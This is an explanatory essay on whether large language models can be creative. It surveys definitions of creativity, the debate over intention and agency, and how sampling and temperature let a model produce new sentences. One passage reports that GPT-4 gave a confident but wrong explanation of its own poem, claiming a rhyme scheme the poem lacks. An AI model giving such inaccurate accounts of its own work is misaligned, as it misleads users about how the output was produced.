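# Can large language models be creative? The arguments, the evidence and the reaction of writers and literary scholars

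## What does it mean to call a text or its author creative?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write. ChatGPT and Gemini run on such models. People use them to produce poems, stories and mathematical proofs, and many readers call some of the results creative. Many writers and literary scholars reject the word. Some think the writing is bad. Others would reject the word however good the writing became, because they use it to describe something that happens in a person.

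These are different complaints, but both use the word "creative" because people apply it to different kinds of thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), the word can describe a person ("Beyoncé is creative"), a process or a product, which can be anything from a sculpture to an idea in someone's head. Most definitions begin with the product and treat people and processes as creative to the extent that they yield creative products.

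### The standard definition

Psychologists mostly agree that a creative product is both original and effective. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger traced the history of this definition in 2012 and credited the psychologist Morris Stein with first stating it clearly in 1953. Researchers now call it the standard definition. Some psychologists write "useful", "fit" or "appropriate to the task" instead of "effective", so a proof is effective if it is valid and a limerick if it is funny. Immanuel Kant remarked in 1790 that "there can be original nonsense", and the requirement of effectiveness excludes it. A random string of letters, for example, is almost always new but is not creative under this definition.

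Philosophers agree that something must be new to be creative, but disagree about whether it must also be valuable. The usual counterexample to a value requirement is an ingenious method of murder or torture, which seems creative but is certainly not good. Berys Gaut answers that the thing need only be good of its kind, and Paisley Livingston that it need only work as a means to its maker's end. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird reject even these weaker requirements. They imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly and so fails as torture, and hold that it may still be creative, provided it is new and its inventor produced it in the right way.

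If Hills and Bird are right, a bad poem can be creative, so finding that readers like machine-written poems would be much weaker evidence of machine creativity than it seems. The finding would matter more on the standard definition, which makes quality one of the two requirements for creativity.

Value is also the half that people are least likely to agree on. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, points out that aesthetic values are hard to put into words, differ between groups and change over time (her examples include beehive hairdos and flared trousers). She concludes that many arguments about creativity are rooted in disagreements about value. A critic who finds rhymed, consoling verse worthless will not call it creative, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

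### New to whom, and surprising in what way?

Boden's definition adds a third condition. She describes creative ideas as "new, surprising, and valuable", and analyses "new" and "surprising" carefully.

Boden calls an idea psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative, or H-creative, if as far as anyone knows nobody has had it before. Every H-creative idea is therefore also P-creative. If a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve, her idea is P-creative, and Boden thinks it would be absurd to deny her credit because Shakespeare had it first. Historians care about H-creativity, but anyone who wants to know how minds come up with ideas should care about P-creativity.

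Boden adds that the girl's remark would deserve less credit if an adult had been encouraging her to use figurative language and had mentioned one or more of the image's ingredients. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner generalises the point, arguing that Isaac Newton's calculus was creative although Gottfried Leibniz also invented it, because Newton did not copy it. If an LLM whose training text includes *Macbeth* produces the image of sleep as a knitter, it is more like a pupil who has read the play than like the girl. Only a comparison with the training text could show whether a less famous image is new to the LLM.

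Surprise, for Boden, comes in three forms, which match three ways of being creative.

- **Combinational creativity** joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Shakespeare's image of sleep as a knitter is her literary example. Random pairing is not enough, because an intelligible path has to connect the two ideas: sleep heals, and knitting mends.
- **Exploratory creativity** finds something new inside an existing style, which Boden calls a conceptual space: a set of elements with rules for combining them. English grammar lets a writer put any number of adjectives before a noun. When Charles Dickens called Scrooge a "squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner", he used seven. The possibility had always been there.
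- **Transformational creativity** changes the rules, so that a writer can now have a thought that the old style ruled out. Someone skilfully writing limericks will never find iambic pentameter dropping from the pen. To write a new sort of limerick, perhaps in blank verse, the poet has to drop or replace a rule of the form.

Boden regards transformation as the deepest of these, and it is the one that admirers of the literary avant-garde usually have in mind. But it is not sharply separated from smaller changes. She compares a style to a map, on which some changes only add roof extensions to a village while others re-route the motorway, and critics can disagree about which has happened. She also thinks it is better to ask how creative something is, and in which ways, than whether it is creative.

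### Product, process, person and reception

In 1961 the American creativity researcher Mel Rhodes sorted the study of creativity into four strands that still organise the field: person, process, product and "press". Press means the surrounding culture, which influences creators and then judges what they make (roughly, "reception"). Anna Jordanous (2016) argues that researchers who build creative software have concentrated on product and process, and that this is not enough to evaluate the software.

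How much the strands matter depends on the kind of work. According to the position paper *Creativity versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems*, people can find a joke funny without knowing how it came about, but in some other domains part of a work's value lies in how its maker produced it. A famous hoax shows that poetry is a hard case.

In 1943 two Australian poets, James McAuley and Harold Stewart, invented a dead poet called Ern Malley. They despised the modernist verse that the magazine *Angry Penguins* printed, and in a single day they made up Malley's life and complete works, trying to write badly. They copied the opening lines of the poem "Culture as Exhibit" from an American report on draining swamps where mosquitoes breed. They sent the poems to the magazine's editor, Max Harris, posing as Malley's sister Ethel. Harris and his friends believed they had found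 a great unknown poet and published the poems in the Autumn 1944 issue. A newspaper exposed the hoax within weeks.

Whether "Culture as Exhibit" is creative depends on whether we judge the product, the process, the person or the reception. The product impressed people who read a great deal of modern poetry, and putting a drainage report into a lyric is a neat combination in Boden's sense. The process seems to disqualify it if copying rules out creativity, and even more so if the maker must be aiming at something good. The person did not exist, and the two real poets behind the name declared the work worthless. The reception swung from acclaim to ridicule and then partly back, although the text never changed, and a major anthology of Australian poetry included all the Malley poems in 1991.

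Two positions emerge from this case that recur throughout the dispute about LLMs. On the product-first view, one judges creativity by the result alone, so the later anthologists were entitled to their verdict. On the process-first view, a result counts as creative only if its maker produced it in the right way. The strictest version is the intentional agency condition, under which only a being acting on its own conscious goals can be creative. McAuley and Stewart had conscious goals, so even that condition does not simply exclude their poem, though their goal was an awkward one.

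Process-first philosophers can grant that a computer behaves as if it were creative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates this question from whether a computer could be creative. It says several programs arguably passed the "as if" test before LLMs became popular, including Harold Cohen's drawing program Aaron, whose pictures hung in the Tate. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) considers whether computers could "really" be creative a philosophical question with no clear answer.

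### How an LLM writes

Judging whether a process is creative requires some idea of how it works. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives a brief account of the process.

The program works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token on the list comes next, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", the token "be" might receive the highest probability. The program adds one token to the text, usually by a weighted random draw from the more likely ones, then repeats the computation on the longer text, perhaps a couple of hundred times for a sonnet.

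A neural network produces the probabilities. It consists of many simple arithmetic units joined by connections, each with an adjustable number called a weight. The weights are set by training on text written by people, without anyone writing down rules of grammar or metre. The network computes probabilities for the next token in a passage, and the training program calculates a penalty from the probability of the token that came next. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of that probability. If "be" had a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1; if it had only 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this across a body of text that often runs to trillions of words.

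Most LLMs are transformers, a design built around a mechanism called attention, which computes how relevant each token is to each of the others. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the network connect "it" with "class". It also lets the last word of a line depend on a rhyme several lines back.

This first stage, pretraining, yields a program that continues text plausibly but is bad at following instructions. Developers therefore train it further on human feedback. *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2023) describes the usual steps. First, the model trains on answers that people have written to sample questions. People then rank alternative answers, and a second model learns to predict their rankings. Finally, the LLM trains to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The rankers' preferences therefore influence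 how a chatbot writes a poem.

After training, a model's weights stay fixed unless someone trains it again. Prompting means steering a model with instructions or examples, without changing its weights. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on selected texts, such as one author's books, which changes the weights.

Prompting complicates the question of credit. Franceschelli and Musolesi take the case of an LLM that writes poems about mathematical theories. The poems may delight an outside reader, but they suspect that the surprise lies in the idea of putting mathematics into verse, which came from the user. They call this effect B-novelty, meaning that something is new only "in the eye of the beholder". The argument seems right about the idea but incomplete about the poem, because someone or something still has to write the lines, as when an editor commissions a sonnet on set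 theory.

We cannot conclude that a program does nothing creative from the claim that it only predicts the next word. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the redescription fallacy. It treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does, and it ignores the later training, which optimises for something other than prediction. Pointing out the fallacy does not show that LLMs have any particular ability, and one has to study the trained models to find out.

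### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The debate over machine creativity began more than a century before anyone built an LLM. In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that nobody ever completed. In 1843 Ada Lovelace translated an article about it by the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea and added her *Notes by the Translator*, which were longer than the article. In the last note she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the machine. She wrote that it has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

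She was more generous to the engine elsewhere in the notes, though people often quote this passage as a flat denial that machines could ever make art. She warned against undervaluing the engine as well as overrating it. She thought it might compose "elaborate and scientific pieces of music" if someone could express the relations between musical sounds in a form it could operate on. She even imagined inventing arbitrary formulas and running them on the engine to get results "we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she doubted this would be more than a philosophical amusement. So she allowed that the engine could produce something its users had not foreseen, but denied that the engine would have originated it.

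Alan Turing (1950), in the paper that proposed what is now called the Turing test, answered several versions of what he called Lady Lovelace's objection. One version is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing replied that nobody can be certain their own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". Another is that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had calculated in a hurry and got his expectations wrong. He thought the objection rested on the mistaken assumption that a mind grasps all the consequences of a fact as soon as it grasps the fact, a mistake he thought philosophers and mathematicians were prone to make. If the assumption were true, merely working out consequences would be worth nothing.

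Turing expected his critic to reply that the surprise came from a creative act in Turing's own mind and did the machine no credit. He answered that being surprised takes just as much of a creative act when the cause is a person or a book. That is true, but it is about the person being surprised, whereas Lovelace's remark was about the machine. His example is also weak evidence of creativity, because a wrong guess about a voltage leads to a surprise but not to anything valuable.

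The remark about the seed is a stronger reply to Lovelace, and it applies directly to LLMs. The Analytical Engine would have followed steps that a person had worked out and punched into cards. An LLM that writes a sonnet follows no steps for sonnet-writing that an engineer could have spelled out, so Lovelace's phrase about knowing how to order the machine no longer fits. Her objection can still be made in another form, that everything the program has to work with came from human texts. Turing's question is whether the same is true of a poet who learned to write by reading. He went on to propose machines that would start like a child's mind and learn through teaching, partly by reward and punishment. He expected that the teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside the pupil.

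## Does creativity require intention?

Lovelace doubted that a machine could originate anything, but most philosophers who now deny that LLMs are creative object for a different reason. They regard creating, like apologising, as something a person does, and they doubt that a program does anything in that sense. If they are right, an LLM could produce a poem that was new, moving and unlike anything in its training text, and still not be creative.

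Helliwell (2024), in *Creativity, Agency, and AI*, sets this argument out in order to question it. Applied to LLMs, it goes as follows.

1. Only an agent can be creative.
2. An agent is a being that can act intentionally.
3. Acting intentionally requires mental states, such as conscious desires and beliefs about what one is doing.
4. LLMs have no such mental states.
5. Therefore LLMs are not creative.

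The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks LLMs are creative has to reject at least one premise. The first three together make up what Pearson, Dennis and Cheong call the intentional agency condition in *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026). They count Berys Gaut, Paisley Livingston, Dustin Stokes and Elliot Samuel Paul among its defenders. They want to abandon the condition, although they grant that current systems do not seem to picture or want a result before producing it.

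### Accidents, sunsets and praise

Gaut imagines someone who accidentally knocks over some paints in a studio. The paint spills onto a canvas and happens to form a beautiful and original picture. He says this person has not been creative, because the picture was pure luck. He published the example in 2010, long before chatbots could write passable verse, so he did not devise it to exclude them. He accepts that chance can play a part in creative work, and calls serendipity "the skilful use of chance". By his account, a painter who saw something promising in the spill and developed it would be creative.

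The example shows that pure luck is not creativity, but not that creativity requires intention. An LLM's sonnet is not lucky in that way, since a user who asks for ten sonnets will get ten recognisable ones. To argue that intention is required, defenders of the condition turn to nature. Gaut points out that oysters make beautiful new pearls and trees grow distinctive canopies, but neither is creative. Paul and Stokes think it would be nonsense to call a sunset creative, because no agent was involved in making it.

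The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many theists could sensibly call a sunset creative, since they believe that an agent made it. Adrian Currie and Derek Turner argue that evolution is creative although nobody directs it. Unlike a sunset, evolution produces variants and keeps the ones that work. If a sunset doesn't seem creative, the reason may therefore be that it lacks a process of trying and selecting, rather than an intention.

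Stokes and Paul also argue from praise in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency* (2021). "Creative" is a term of praise, they write, and we do not praise what no agent did, or what an agent did only by accident. A snowboarder who happens to trace a beautiful pattern in the snow on the way down earns no praise for it. If praise is appropriate only where someone is responsible, and a program is responsible for nothing, then it is a mistake to call the program creative.

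Whether the argument from praise works depends on the kind of praise involved. Praising a person often means saying that they deserve credit, such as thanks or a prize. Calling a sunset beautiful also expresses a good opinion, but it doesn't imply that the sunset deserves anything. Pearson and colleagues accordingly treat "creative" as a word of approval that becomes praise when we apply it to people but not when we apply it to a machine. Langland-Hassan goes further in *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and suggests that creativity is linked with praise only because we are in the habit of praising artists.

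Paul and Stokes seem right about credit, since hardly anyone would give an LLM prize money for a poem, even one they admired. But people also use "creative" to describe an ability, as when a teacher tells a colleague which pupils are creative, and it is less obvious that this use implies that anyone deserves credit.

### Understanding, imagination and curiosity

Surprisingly, Gaut's own case against creative computers rests on what he calls flair rather than on agency. He requires a creative process to show flair, which he explains by listing what it excludes. The list includes spilled paint, painting by numbers, which leaves no room for judgment, and a mechanical search through every possible combination. It also includes chimpanzees that paint attractive pictures only because a trainer takes the paper away in time. Gaut says these chimpanzees cannot evaluate their own work and do not know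 when to stop.

Gaut thinks that flair requires understanding, and he relies on the philosopher John Searle to claim that computers may have none. In Searle's thought experiment, a man in a closed room answers messages in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding any of them. Searle holds that a computer is in the same position.

In *Can AI Create with flair?* (2026), Helliwell replies that many philosophers reject Searle's conclusion, and that Gaut sometimes requires only "understanding or skill". Skill may be enough, since a great actor need not be able to explain a performance and great athletes do not always make great coaches. Helliwell argues that a trained network meets Gaut's tests for a skill because it learns an ability that not every system has, and it improves with practice.

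Her reply fits some machines better than others. Her example of evaluation is an image generator made of two networks, one of which scores the other's pictures during training. An LLM has no second network scoring each line as it writes. The nearest equivalent is the model of people's preferences that developers use in training. Unlike the chimpanzee, an LLM finishes its own poems. It can also criticise and revise a draft, though it usually does so because someone asked.

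Gaut holds that creativity requires understanding, while other philosophers hold that it requires imagination. Pearson and colleagues include among the latter Sean Dorrance Kelly, who argued in 2019 that an AI cannot be an artist. SelfAwarePatterns' *AI and creativity* (2019), a response to Kelly, instead takes his main point to be that creativity is in the eye of the beholder and that people are unlikely to recognise a machine's achievements as creative. There was already an exception to this prediction. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it played a move that experts thought no human would play. Lee said he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities until he saw the move, and concluded, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

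According to Langland-Hassan, Amy Kind argues that we know other people have used their imagination partly because they can tell us how they worked, so we may not be able to judge whether machines have used imagination until they can do the same. Langland-Hassan tried this with GPT-4, an LLM that OpenAI released in 2023, by asking it to write a twelve-line poem and then explain its choices. It produced a confident list that included choosing an ABAB rhyme scheme, but the poem rhymes AABB.

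He takes the slip lightly and points out that artists often cannot say where their best ideas came from either. But the slip suggests that GPT-4 was composing a plausible explanation, not reporting how it had written the poem. Even a correct answer would not have shown that it was reporting its process, since anyone can work out the rhyme scheme of a finished poem.

Imagination is not enough for creativity, and it may not be necessary either. Stokes points out in *Imagination and Creativity* that anyone can imagine the sun setting over the sea without being creative. Kind herself doubts that creativity always requires imagination. She describes a student called Marisol, who solves a difficult mathematical problem in an unusual way without picturing anything or pausing to consider what to do next.

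The psychologist Mark Runco, who co-wrote the history of the standard definition, holds that AI is capable only of "pseudo-creativity". He thinks it makes no sense to believe that machines have intentions, though people may attribute intentions to them. Since an LLM's poem can be both original and effective, Runco has to add a requirement to the standard definition to exclude it. Calling the poem "pseudo-creative" doesn't justify excluding it, so his position depends on the case for requiring intention.

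In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation* (2023), Lindsay Brainard grants that systems such as ChatGPT produce new and valuable things and may count as creative in a thin sense of the word. But she thinks they lack responsibility and curiosity, which matter to the kind of creativity we prize in people.

On responsibility, Brainard borrows the philosopher Gary Watson's idea that actions that express what we stand for belong to us in a stronger sense than, say, our clumsiness on the dance floor. She had ChatGPT write a sonnet in praise of cheese, and found it funny and recognisably a sonnet. Yet it would be absurd to conclude that ChatGPT has a sense of humour or deeply appreciates cheese.

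Brainard also uses an example from Susan Wolf about the painter El Greco, whose figures are strangely elongated. If an eye condition had prevented him from seeing this, he would still have made the paintings intentionally, but Wolf thinks we should no longer judge him by what we see in them. Brainard applies this to the poet who cannot taste cheese.

This shows that we can learn nothing from the sonnet about its author's love of cheese, but the same is true of much human writing. A copywriter who dislikes cheese can write an ingenious advertisement for it. Brainard can answer that the advertisement still expresses something about the copywriter, such as pride in the job, and it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for ChatGPT.

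Brainard argues that creativity requires curiosity, which she defines as a motivation to pursue things like knowledge and understanding. She compares two carpenters who each build a beautiful doll's house. One copies an elaborate plan from a library book without much interest in the work. The other has only a vague idea and works partly out of a desire to see what she can make. Brainard considers only the second carpenter creative.

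However, the carpenters differ in two ways, since one is both bored and following a plan. If a bored carpenter improvised a clever new joint because she wanted to get home early, most people would probably call that creative. Brainard could reply that even she wanted to find out what would hold. But that is such a weak form of curiosity that a program searching for a solution might have it too.

Her evidence that ChatGPT has no curiosity includes its own statement that it has no preferences. That is poor evidence, because developers train chatbots in how to talk about themselves. Langland-Hassan notes that GPT-4 denied being conscious, while Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on the same model, said that it had an aim. Her description of the technology is also out of date, because she relied on early tests of GPT-4 that found it had no "inner dialogue" in which to work through a problem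 and criticise its own steps. Many newer models write out long passages of reasoning before they answer, and revise as they go.

Her better point is that an LLM may inherit preferences from its designers, its training text and the people who rated its answers, but these preferences "do not matter to the model". Having the model reason at greater length does not obviously change that.

### Neither accidental nor intended

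Many artists say that they do not work from conscious goals either. Langland-Hassan quotes Paul Simon, who tries not to think about what a song should say, because whatever he makes up deliberately comes from television or the newspaper. Neil Young writes until he notices himself trying ("As soon as I start thinking, I quit"), then waits for another idea. Langland-Hassan concludes that songs like these arise without anyone intending them, and that we can hardly demand more of a machine.

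Gaut can answer part of this, because he holds that someone who is being creative cannot know in advance precisely both the end and the means of reaching it. Maria Kronfeldner similarly says that creative ideas arrive spontaneously, without full foresight or control.

Artists' testimony rules out a strict version of the intention condition, in which the writer must have the poem in mind before writing it, but it doesn't rule out a looser one. Young sits down to write songs, decides when to stop, and presumably throws some of the results away. The songwriting as a whole is intentional, even if the individual lines are not.

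Langland-Hassan's more original suggestion is that a work can be neither intended nor accidental. If someone strums a guitar tuned to an open chord, the notes harmonise, and this is no accident even if the player had no particular harmony in mind. He thinks Young's experiences and genes have tuned him similarly, so that songs can "ring out" of him unplanned. Training tunes a neural network too, and its output reflects that tuning. On this view, spilled paint is not creative because nothing tuned it.

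Brainard had already agreed that chatbots do not produce their results by accident, but she denies that this is enough to make them creative. Her houseplants grow towards the window neither by accident nor by intention. Both sides accept that some results are neither accidental nor intended, but they disagree about whether producing such results can be creative. Tuning alone cannot settle the question, because natural selection has tuned the houseplant to find light and the oyster to make pearls. Someone who thinks the oyster is obviously not creative needs a further reason to treat an LLM differently.

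Part of that reason could be the range of what a system produces. An oyster makes only pearls, whereas an LLM can write a sonnet on cheese and then a ghost story. Langland-Hassan worries instead that LLMs lack an individual character. A model trained on almost everything may express no particular perspective, and he wonders whether models trained on small, carefully chosen collections would do better. He also sets a fairly low bar, asking whether AI is creative in the sense that an ordinary adult is, and admits that a professional poet would probably find his example of GPT-4's verse bad.

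### Creativity as an ability

Pearson and colleagues think that tuning is on the right track but too loose. A machine that made one good painting and then broke down might have been lucky, and one that kept making the same painting would be dull. They propose that creativity is an ability. To have it is to be organised so that one could produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not at random. We cannot observe this organisation directly, so we infer it from signs, none of which is essential.

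The most obvious sign is repeated success. They say that if a black box kept turning out masterpieces, we would call it creative even if it could tell us nothing about its intentions. Another is controlled unpredictability, since pure rule-following leads to repetition and pure randomness to nonsense. LLMs have this because they draw at random from the more probable tokens. (Pearson and colleagues also say that users' input continually modifies the weights. That is wrong for ordinary use, but the random draw is enough for their purposes.)

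An LLM can change its approach if a user interrupts a story to complain that it is unoriginal, and this responsiveness is a further sign of intention. The fact that a system's designers built it to produce new and valuable work is also some evidence.

In this account, intentions serve as evidence. If a novelist announces what she is going to write, writes it and then explains how she did it, we can be fairly sure that it was no fluke. Pearson and colleagues apply this reasoning to Emily Brontë, who wrote only one novel, *Wuthering Heights*. She planned the book, worked on it for a long time and overcame obstacles, so we can infer that she could have written another. They think we are more confident about people than about machines because we usually know much more about how people work.

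This reply is the most useful because it makes the question about LLMs partly empirical. Researchers can check whether a model keeps producing new and valuable work or settles into a formula, and a formulaic model would have less of the ability.

But the proposal will not persuade everyone who accepts the intentional agency condition. Paul and Stokes could say that the black box is the case in dispute, and that we would be right to call it creative only if it contained an agent. Pearson and colleagues are also willing to call trees and evolution creative, though to a lesser degree. Someone who finds that absurd will see it as a reason to reject the theory.

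To support their case, they counted the phrase "creative AI" in Google's corpus of books up to 2022 and in a large collection of online newspapers and magazines from 2010 to 2022, and compared it with "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer". Use of "creative AI" rises steeply in books from about 2017, and the news data also show a recent increase. They conclude that authors and journalists are increasingly comfortable describing AI as creative.

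The counts cannot show that. As Pearson and colleagues concede, the phrase may occur in a sentence denying that any such thing exists, or in a neutral report of the debate. It can also mean AI for creative work, just as, Brainard notes, we might call a painter's brush and palette creative tools. The news figures are absolute counts, so they would rise if the collection contained more text from later years or if journalists wrote more about AI.

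The data also stop too early. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so the counts cover almost none of the discussion since chatbots became popular. A better study would take sentences about AI and creativity, including recent ones, and sort them by whether they affirm or deny that AI can be creative.

Survey evidence is more directly relevant and less favourable to the proposal. In a 2022 study by Caterina Moruzzi, people judged artificial systems to be less creative and less agent-like than humans, and the two judgments were correlated. This is roughly what one would expect if people connected creativity with agency, but it does not show that they think creativity requires agency.

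Good evidence about how people use the word "creative" would weaken Paul and Stokes's remark about the sunset, which itself appeals to how we talk, but it would not affect Brainard's position. She accepts that people use "creative" for anything that yields new and valuable things, and says she is asking about something else.

### Does the intention belong to the programmer or the user?

Someone who accepts the intentional agency condition can still find intentions behind a machine's poem in the people involved. Allison Parrish writes programs that generate poetry and regards them as tools. She says that her books are by her and not by "Allison Parrish and a poetry bot", just as a Pollock painting is not by Pollock and a paint can. Popa makes a related argument about moral responsibility in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), which holds that AI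 systems can identify and pursue goals, but that people remain responsible for what the systems do because the systems depend on human goals and values that went into their design.

Parrish has a strong claim to authorship of her books because she writes the code and knows what she wants from it. It is harder for anyone to claim authorship of a poem generated by a large commercial LLM, because the engineers who trained it had no particular poem in mind and a user who asks for a sonnet writes none of the lines.

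One picture in Langland-Hassan's chapter involved even less human contribution. He asked GPT-4 for a good prompt for an interesting image about creativity, imagination and AI, and pasted its answer into the image generator Midjourney.

Pearson and colleagues object to this kind of derived intention, arguing that none of the people involved can foresee what the system will produce. Cross reports in *Tool, Collaborator, or Participant* that Jason Allen, who won the amateur digital arts prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with a picture he made with Midjourney, was "blown away" by the quality of the images.

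But if Gaut is right that creators never know exactly where they will end up, then surprise does not disqualify Allen. It would also disqualify Pollock, who presumably did not foresee every drip. It seems better to ask how many of the choices that make the work good came from the person. Someone who accepts the first sonnet is more like a patron than a poet, because they have made very few of those choices, while someone who writes the program, or who rejects fifty drafts and rewrites the fifty-first, has made many.

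Brainard considered whether the engineers, the people who rated the model's answers, the poets in the training text or she herself was responsible for her cheese sonnet. She concluded that none of them seemed to be, and that ChatGPT was not either. This leaves a funny poem whose merits are nobody's achievement. That is no problem on the product-first view, but it is slightly uncomfortable for a defender of the condition, because when we come across jokes like the poem's, we normally look for somebody to praise.

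### Goals without consciousness

One can also hold that creativity requires agency but define agency less strictly. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may treat a system as having beliefs and goals whenever doing so helps us predict its behaviour, and that we do much the same with one another. Helliwell argues more narrowly that the reasons for including agency in a definition of creativity do not require intentional action. A minimal kind of agency, in which a process aims at some end, would be enough. A Go program aims at winning, which distinguishes it from spilled paint whether or not the program is conscious.

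LLMs do not fit this picture as neatly as Go programs. Their training rewarded good predictions and then answers that people liked, but when an LLM writes a sonnet, the aim seems to come from whoever asked for it. *Addressing the "Why?" in Computational Creativity* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2017) raised the same problem about earlier creative software, observing that such systems generally cannot explain why they are being creative without ultimately referring to their designers' goals. It proposed a minimal model of intentional agency, not based on humans, to address this.

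Having an aim also comes in degrees. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2025), Shea argues that an agent must have goals that fit together to some extent, as well as pursue them. An LLM will praise cheese in one conversation and denounce dairy farming in the next. A human writer for hire might do both, but we could explain this by a steadier purpose, such as earning a living. In *Representation and Agency* (2026), Shea adds that engineers who want to build real agents will have to give them consistency and unity of purpose, and that accounts of AI agency have largely overlooked this. If Shea is right, today's chatbots may fall short of agency for a reason that is unrelated to consciousness and that engineers could in principle remove.

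Katherine Thomson-Jones (2026) thinks the obstacle is permanent. In *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Thomson-Jones accepts that an artist can be creative while following rules, but only as an agent. The rules that define generative AI model certain functions of agency, but on this view they cannot amount to agency itself.

Whether a simulated agent is a real agent depends on what agency is. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, but a simulated calculation gives a real answer. If being an agent just means reliably pursuing goals, then a good enough model of an agent would be one, as with the calculation. If it requires that something matters to the agent, the model might only simulate agency, as with the storm.

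Pearson and colleagues report that the Cambridge philosopher Tom McClelland calls this part of the debate a "dialectical stalemate". Believers in machine creativity can simply deny that agency requires consciousness, and opponents can insist that it does.

The opponent also has to show that LLMs are not conscious, which is harder than the numbered argument suggests. A chatbot's denials that it is conscious are little evidence, and so are its occasional claims to have feelings. McClelland told Thought Economics that we do not know whether AI could be conscious. On his view, even someone who fully accepts the intentional agency condition cannot yet conclude that LLMs are not creative, and can say only that they do not know.

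## Can a system trained to predict text produce something new?

A simpler objection to machine creativity, which doesn't depend on a theory of consciousness, is that an LLM is trained on existing text and so can only return some mixture of that text. Since 2021, critics have used the phrase "stochastic parrot" for this idea, meaning a program that repeats what it has taken in with a little randomness added.

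This recombination argument is attractive because its premises are true. Developers train the model on existing text, and the model writes by drawing words from the probabilities it has learned. But the word "mixture" is ambiguous. It might mean copied passages, familiar phrases in a new order, or new sentences that stay within the ideas and styles of the training text. A teacher would punish a pupil for copying, but might give top marks to an essay that stayed within the ideas and styles of the reading list.

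### How sampling produces unseen sentences

Even a program much cruder than an LLM can write sentences that are not in its training text. Suppose that text is "Sleep heals the body", "Sleep restores the mind" and "Rain heals the ground", and the program records only which word follows which. It starts with "Sleep" two times in three and "Rain" one time in three, then repeatedly picks at random from the words that followed the current word in the training text. After "the", it may choose "body", "mind" or "ground". It can write nine sentences, six of them new. One of the new sentences is "Rain heals the mind", which comes up one time in nine.

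This program is strictly a recombiner, because every pair of neighbouring words in its output comes from its training text. It will never write "Rain restores", which does not occur there. An LLM can write pairs that are not in its training text. Its network computes a score for every token on its list from all the preceding text, and if rain and sleep often appear in similar settings, "restores" may score well after either.

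The program then turns the scores into probabilities. It divides each score by a number called the temperature, raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the result, and divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

P(wordᵢ) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sᵢ is the score of word i and T is the temperature. Suppose the text so far is "Sleep that" and only three words can come next.

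| Word | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| heals | 2 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| restores | 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| knits | 0 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

At temperature 1 the three powers of *e* are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probability of "heals" is 7.39 divided by 11.11, or 0.67. Temperature 2 halves the scores to 1, 0.5 and 0, which brings the probabilities closer together. The program almost always picks "heals" at a temperature near zero, and picks among the three words almost evenly at a very high one.

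If an LLM has three reasonable options at each of forty steps, it can write 3⁴⁰ different passages, or about 12 million trillion, far more than the trillions of words in its training text. So it easily writes sentences that nobody has written before. People also do this in most conversations without being considered creative.

### Unlikely is not the same as original

Raising the temperature makes unlikely words more likely, which doesn't necessarily make the text more creative. Suppose a fourth candidate, "butters", has a score of 0, the same as "knits". Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the probability of each word from about 8% to about 16%. "Sleep that knits" could begin an image that makes sense, whereas "Sleep that butters" is probably the start of what Kant called original nonsense. But the two words are equally likely at any temperature, and "knits" would be more likely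 only if the network gave it a higher score.

An unlikely word can even lead the program into a quotation. If it draws "knits" after "Sleep that", it may well continue with "up the ravell'd sleave of care", because the line from *Macbeth* appears many times in its training text. After "Sleep that knits up the", the word "ravell'd" is probably close to certain.

Probable words can also add up to something new. Most lines of a good proof are routine, and most words of a good joke are ones anybody would use. The originality is in what they lead to, which the probability of any single word does not measure.

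### Searching the web for a text's phrases

Researchers can test for copying directly. They take a passage, look up each run of words of a certain length in a huge collection of web text, and mark the words that belong to a match. The share of unmarked words is a measure of novelty. *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, by Lu and colleagues, is an early example.

The result depends heavily on the length of the runs. Suppose we compare "Rain heals the mind" with the three training sentences above. Every two-word run has a match, so the sentence scores 0% for novelty. Among the three-word runs, "Rain heals the" has a match but "heals the mind" does not, so only "mind" is left unmarked and the score is 25%. The four-word run has no match, so the score is 100%. A sensible study therefore reports scores for several lengths. It also removes copies of the passage itself from the web text, since otherwise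 a famous novelist's own writing would be counted as copied.

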